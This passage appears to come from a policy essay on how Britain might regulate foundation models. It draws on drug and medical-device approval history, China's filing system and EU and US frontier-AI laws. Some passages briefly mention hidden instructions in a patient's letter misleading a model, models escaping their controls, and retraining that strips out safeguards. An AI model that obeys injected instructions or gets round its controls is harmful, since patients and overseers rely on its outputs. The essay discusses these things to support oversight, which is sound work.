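Older medical AI usually had one task, such as predicting sepsis, and learned it from a particular group of patients. Its performance tended to decline as patients and treatments changed, so it made sense to monitor each model on its own task. A language model instead learns general skills that many tools use. If it summarises long documents badly, every tool that gives it long documents may perform worse.

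In one example, a hospital uses a model in three tools, which summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write instructions for patients going home. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely to reveal a pattern. When the hospital combines the results from all three, it finds that the omissions happen when the input is too long. It then adds a step to each tool that shortens the input.

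An invented example shows why combining the results helps. Suppose each of the three tools normally leaves out something important in four documents a week, and one week each does so in seven. Chance alone would produce seven or more for any one tool in about one week in nine, so the hospital would probably ignore it. The combined total is 21 instead of 12, and chance would produce a total that high in only about one week in 86.

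The method is still a proposal, and Kellogg and colleagues don't report a trial of it. They suggest that automated checks, including other language models, look for errors and pass suspect cases to people. The MHRA found with Safe Summarisation that one language model's judgement of another was not enough assurance by itself, which supports keeping people involved. Very high-risk tasks would probably need their own monitoring as well, because a missing allergy is far more dangerous in a prescription than in an appointment letter, even if the same weakness caused both.

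The hospital would also need to know which model each product uses, because it might not realise that products from three different companies shared one. Kellogg and colleagues hope that hospitals will eventually combine their findings, which would require them to record their use of AI in a standard way but not to share patients' data. They also want doctors to keep practising important tasks without AI, because a hospital that depends on a tool will find it hard to switch off.

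### Dividing the work

One way to combine AI Now's and Ritchie's arguments is to check the model for severe dangers common to all uses, and each product for fitness for its purpose. A specialist regulator would ask whether the model gives serious help with biological weapons or escapes its controls. The MHRA would ask whether the notes are accurate, and the FCA whether a bank's tool treats borrowers fairly. Each regulator would judge questions it understood, and the London company wouldn't have to repeat tests for dangers it couldn't fix.

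This division deals poorly with ordinary faults that many products share. A model leaving out the word "no", for example, is too minor a fault for a regulator that looks for catastrophes, and each product regulator may see only a few cases. Sector regulators could refer suspected model faults to the specialist regulator, which would need the power to question the developer even when no catastrophe was likely.

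A model's approval also shouldn't be a reason to skip checks on the products built from it. A model that is safe when it only drafts text may be dangerous when a company lets it issue prescriptions. The Numan workshop shows how harmless features can combine into something riskier, which only someone who examines the whole product will see. A company that retrains an open-weight model may undo its safeguards, so it should take on the developer's duties for whatever it changed.

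The two levels of checking would work only if information passed between them in both directions.

| Information | Who provides it | Who needs it | How it would help in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version tested, the results and the conditions | Developer | Both regulators and the product maker | The London company can confirm that it uses the version that passed |
| Known weaknesses | Developer | Product maker | The company can split up consultations that are too long for the model |
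| Notice of changes | Developer | Product maker, then the hospital | The company can test the new version before doctors use it |
| Tools and permissions added to the model | Product maker | Both regulators | They can see whether the software only drafts notes or can also act on them |
| Faults that seem to come from the model | Hospital and product maker | Both regulators and the developer | They can warn other products that use the same model |
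| Which products depend on the model | Hosts and product makers | Both regulators | They know which hospitals need a replacement if the model fails |

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of most general-purpose models to tell companies that build on those models about their abilities and limits. Many of these developers also sell in Britain, so a similar British duty would add little work for them. It would also be easier to adopt than most rules for models, because it would not require approval before release or a decision about how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

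The specialist regulator and product makers should receive different levels of detail. The London company needs to know that hidden instructions in a patient's letter can mislead the model, and how to reduce the risk, but it doesn't need a working attack. The regulator could hold the evidence of the attack and give product makers a warning they can use.

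## What have approval systems prevented, and what have they cost?

If Britain required approval for foundation models and for the riskiest products built on them, users might have to wait for two approvals. The wait is worthwhile only if approval prevents enough harm. Medicine provides decades of evidence on approval systems, but for a different kind of product. Several governments now regulate AI, but the oldest of their rules covered here dates from 2023.

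The harm that approval systems prevent is harder to measure than the harm they miss. Researchers can count the victims of a dangerous drug that a regulator approved, but they usually have no record of the harm that a rejected drug would have caused.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is an exception, because some countries sold the drug and the United States did not. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, thought the safety evidence was weak and kept asking for more. Britain didn't license medicines then, and British doctors had been prescribing thalidomide since 1958. By the time its makers withdrew it in late 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, including about 2,000 in Britain and 17 known cases in the United States.

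Kelsey's main early concern was nerve damage, which a British doctor had reported, and she had not predicted the birth defects. The delay protected American families largely because people elsewhere took the drug first and its effects became apparent there. A British approval requirement for AI could similarly give faults time to appear in other countries, but only if the model was released there first.

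### What approval misses

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) studied all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, following them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. According to the abstract, which katheride reproduces in *Hot Topics*, 71 of the products (32%) had a new safety problem after approval. There were 123 such events: 59 safety announcements, 61 new boxed warnings, which are the FDA's most serious kind, and three withdrawals.

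Supporters of a gate can point out that only three of the 222 products were withdrawn as unsafe, but the first problem typically took 4.2 years to emerge, which supporters of monitoring can cite. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be 0.3% under the 3/n rule, or 3,000 cases among a million patients. Downing's study followed only approved drugs, so it can't show how many dangerous ones the FDA kept out.

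The study also found that products the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as others, after allowing for other differences. Those that went through accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a promising drug on early evidence, had 2.2 times as many. But products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many. The most likely explanation is that easy cases are quick to review and difficult ones take until close to the deadline. If so, a British AI regulator should be able to pause the clock on a difficult model, but it has no reason to review the others slowly.

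*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 later had a safety action, and two left the market for safety reasons. The 69% isn't comparable with Downing's 32%, because it includes ordinary new warnings on the label. Many patients with advanced cancer would accept the extra risk of accelerated approval. The FDA now relies more on evidence gathered after approval, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

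### Medical devices that use AI

Medical devices containing AI are closer to the Leeds surgery's software. Most reach the American market through a route called 510(k), which is much weaker than the approval process for implanted defibrillators. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the maker has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, not that it helps patients.

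*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls, most of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

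A later analysis makes this evidence for testing before sale less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices from the same FDA list, so the two samples overlap heavily. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Ren and colleagues then allowed for other differences, such as whether the product included hardware. For a typical device with no safety reports against it, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The margins of error were wide enough to include no difference.

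Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Products combining software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone. Software may be safer, but its makers can also correct it with updates that they never label as recalls, which Lee and colleagues could not count. Among recalled devices, the most common problem in safety reports was that people had not used the software as its maker expected. A laboratory test can easily miss that kind of problem, and foundation models have many more possible uses than a scanner.

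### Pelvic mesh

Britain's regulation of pelvic mesh failed seriously, both before and after the product went on sale. Surgeons used the mesh, a synthetic net, to treat incontinence and prolapse, which are common after childbirth. Many women recovered well, but others were left with chronic pain, damaged organs or difficulty walking. The Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review, led by Baroness Cumberlege, heard from more than 700 people about mesh and two medicines. Its report, *First Do No Harm* (2020), called the healthcare system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive".

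Private certifiers assessed devices before sale under European rules, and the MHRA had no part in it. A mesh kit for incontinence reached Britain in 1998, and by 2001 inserting it was the most common operation for the condition. Short studies had supported its launch, although surgeons meant it to stay in the body for life and some complications took years to appear. Researchers who followed up patients often asked whether the operation had cured the incontinence but not about pain or sex. Women who complained said that doctors dismissed them, sometimes blaming the menopause.

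The NHS paused most mesh operations for incontinence in July 2018, 20 years after the mesh kit arrived. Even then, nobody knew how many women had received mesh or how many it had harmed, because Britain had no complete register. The Cumberlege review recommended that the MHRA assess devices before sale, in proportion to their risk, and approve them in stages as evidence accumulated. It also recommended a database of every implant. The government accepted reform of the MHRA but refused a payment scheme for mesh patients, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

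The mesh case is good evidence against relying on a light check before sale and voluntary reports afterwards, but weaker evidence that a stricter check before sale would have been enough. The Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review thought that recording every adverse event among early patients might have revealed the severe pain much sooner, but not the complications that took years to develop. To detect those, doctors would have needed to know who had which implant. The Leeds surgery could similarly record which version of the model drafted each note, so that it could find the patients affected by a fault discovered two years later.

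American regulators made a related mistake with surgical mesh. The FDA cleared an early mesh sling in 1996, and its maker recalled it in 1999 after it caused more injuries than expected. Later mesh products still reached the market by claiming equivalence to earlier ones, through chains of comparison that led back partly to the recalled sling. An AI regulator could repeat this mistake if it approved each model merely for being no more dangerous than the last one.

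### The cost of waiting

The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application for review, or six months for those that might be a major improvement. The MHRA's target for a full national assessment is 150 days. The FDA charged about $4.7 million in 2026 for an application with clinical data. Trials cost more. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median main trial for a new drug cost $19 million. Including failures and the cost of tying up money for years, most estimates put the cost of developing a drug at $1 billion or more. A company would do some of that work without a regulator.

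A frontier developer could afford fees and trials on this scale, but not easily a ten-month wait.

Regulation can also kill patients by delaying good drugs, but newspapers can name only the victims of bad ones. Critics therefore argue that officials are too cautious. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the stricter American law of 1962 had more than halved the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists replied that the decline had started earlier and that many of the missing drugs would not have worked.

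The history of heart drugs called beta blockers shows both the benefits and the harms of slow approval. The pharmacologist William Wardell argued in the 1970s that one of them, practolol, which was already on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Within a few years, British doctors found that practolol could badly damage the eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use. But safer beta blockers do save lives, so American patients probably died because the FDA was slow to approve wider use of them.

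The same trade-off applies to a foundation model. Suppose reviewing it takes d months, and the model would save B more lives a month than older models do. Without a review, it has a probability p of causing a disaster that kills H people, and reviewers would catch the danger with probability c. The review saves more lives than are lost to the delay if p × c × H is greater than d × B.

If a three-month review delays a model that would save 20 lives a month, 60 people die whom the model would have saved. In this example, the review also has an even chance of catching a possible disaster that would kill 100,000 people.

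| Chance of a disaster without review | Expected lives saved by the review | Lives lost to delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 60 |

All these figures are invented, and the result depends mostly on the real probability, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. But the regulator partly controls the length of the delay. If most of the review took place during training and held up the launch by only two weeks, the delay would lead to 10 deaths, and the gate would be worthwhile in the middle row too.

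### China's filing system

China has the clearest example of a national approval system for generative AI. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The company first tests the service against a technical standard. The local office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, then checks the results and tests the model, and the national office reviews the application. Officials call this "filing", but a company is not allowed to launch the service until the process is complete.

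The standard published in 2024 lists 31 risks, including content that undermines the state, discrimination and inaccurate answers. A company must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

China had 64 filed generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). By then, another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration, which is for products that call on a model already filed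 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*).

The figure of 1,245 overstates the number of separate frontier models. According to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*, developers had made 109 of Beijing's then 201 filed models by further training models already on the list. In February 2026 the city said that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). The city was praising its own service, and other provinces may be slower.

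Foreign companies can wait much longer. Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported that China cleared them in July 2026, with the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba as Apple's expected partners. Apple's Tim Cook confirmed the approval in October, according to *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (China Daily, 2026). *Apple Plans December Launch for Apple Intelligence in China* (Levytam, 2026) described plans to start in December with older features only. The filing rules don't fully explain the wait of about two years, because Apple also had to find local partners during a trade dispute.

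China has processed hundreds of applications a year without stopping its own industry, and Chinese developers still make many of the best open-weight models. The system also makes models easier to trace, because a live product must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. Under a similar rule in Britain, the Leeds surgery would know which model its software used.

It is much less clear what the filing system has prevented. The regulator lists the services that completed filing, but does not identify those it refused or made safer. It still had to deal with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Without knowing how many of those had completed filing, nobody can tell whether the filing system failed or companies avoided it. Many of the tests also serve censorship, and the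 system does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Europe, California and New York

Western rules for frontier developers rely on the developer's own decision to release a model. The table gives the main duties.

| Law | By the time of release | After release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks; under the code of practice, send the Commission a model report | Monitor the model, update the report and disclose serious incidents | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
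| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report incidents within 72 hours | None; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

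The strictest EU duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes. Under the code, the developer writes a framework that defines how much risk it will accept, and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It must test the model and estimate how likely and how serious the possible harms are. If the risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria, the developer must not release the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

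The model report explains why the developer thinks the risks are acceptable. After release, the developer collects users' feedback and information about breaches, gives independent evaluators free access, and decides whether the report needs updating. The Commission receives the report but doesn't have to accept it before release, so the EU does not have a true approval system for these models.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, order restrictions, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that expects restrictions may fix a problem before launch, so these powers could have some of the effect of requiring approval before release.

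The code has already led developers to produce some documents that British regulators have no right to see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The rules' effect on model safety is harder to judge, because most of these companies had already published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. Four months of enforcement is also too short to show whether developers will delay European launches.

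California's law is mainly about disclosure. It applies most fully to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which an approval check at release would miss. The law has made safety promises easier to enforce, because a developer that ignores its published framework now breaks the law. However, a developer can still write a weak framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this.

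New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The law therefore provides no evidence of what such a ban would have done, and there is no record yet of how it works as a disclosure law.

### Drugs stay the same

Downing and colleagues could follow a drug for more than a decade because its molecule didn't change, whereas developers keep updating their models. Ren and colleagues found that the median recall of an AI device came 458 days after authorisation. A developer might replace a foundation model twice in that time. A slow harm could therefore appear after the model that caused it had been replaced, and that model's approval would provide little evidence about its successor.

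Medical devices are a better comparison than drugs in this respect, because their makers also update them, sometimes under change control plans.

A company and the regulator usually agree beforehand which results, called endpoints, a drug trial will measure. Some trials use a surrogate endpoint, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because waiting to see whether patients live longer would take years. The trial in which novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks also used a surrogate, because it would be unethical to measure how many of them could make a weapon. Cancer researchers can later check whether shrinking tumours did lead to longer lives, but there is no comparable check for biological attacks.

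China's filing standard shows that a government can set numerical pass marks for a general model. China can do this partly because its officials decide which answers are acceptable. Meeting a pass mark doesn't prove that a model will cause less harm, as the mesh studies that measured only incontinence showed.

Insurers also help enforce drug approval. Carpenter and Ezell note that insurers pay mainly for recognised treatments, which makes unapproved drugs hard to sell. Public buyers in Britain could create similar pressure by insisting on tested models. AI Now Institute researchers found that the FDA has far less power over a drug once it is on sale, and a much worse record of using that power well. That is a good reason to make some difficult decisions before a model is released.

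### Comparing release dates and incidents

The start of EU enforcement in August 2026 makes it possible to better measure how much regulation delays or prevents access to frontier models. Researchers could record when each model reached users in the United States, Britain and the EU, before and after that date. Suppose the delay after the American launch grew from 10 to 15 days in Britain and from 20 to 50 days in the EU. Enforcement might then explain 25 of the EU's 30 extra days, since Britain's delay also grew by 5. Researchers would also need to count models that never arrived and ask developers why, because privacy or competition law may be responsible.

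Incident rates are harder to compare. A law that requires incident reports will make harm look more common even if it is falling, so researchers would need to look for incidents in the same way everywhere, for example by checking a sample of medical notes. Rare incidents may also be too few for a useful comparison. A fall from 10 to 5 in a year could easily be chance, unlike a fall from 1,000 to 500.

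Even with good data, comparing British and European incident rates could fail to show that testing had worked. If European testing made a developer repair a model before launching it worldwide, British users would benefit as much as Europeans, and the two rates would look the same. To detect this, regulators would have to publish what they found before each release, whether the developer already knew, and what the developer changed as a result. China could do this for the applications it refuses, and AISI could start with the problems it already reports to developers.

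Britain could run an experiment to measure the effects of approval for ordinary products. The NHS might take 60 note-taking tools that are safe enough to try, randomly choose 30 for an independent check before use, and let the others start immediately under the same monitoring. After a year, it could compare the two groups on serious errors per million notes, hours saved by doctors, and how long the tools took to come into use. Such an experiment would be unethical for models that might help to make a biological weapon, so decisions about those will have to rest on weaker evidence.
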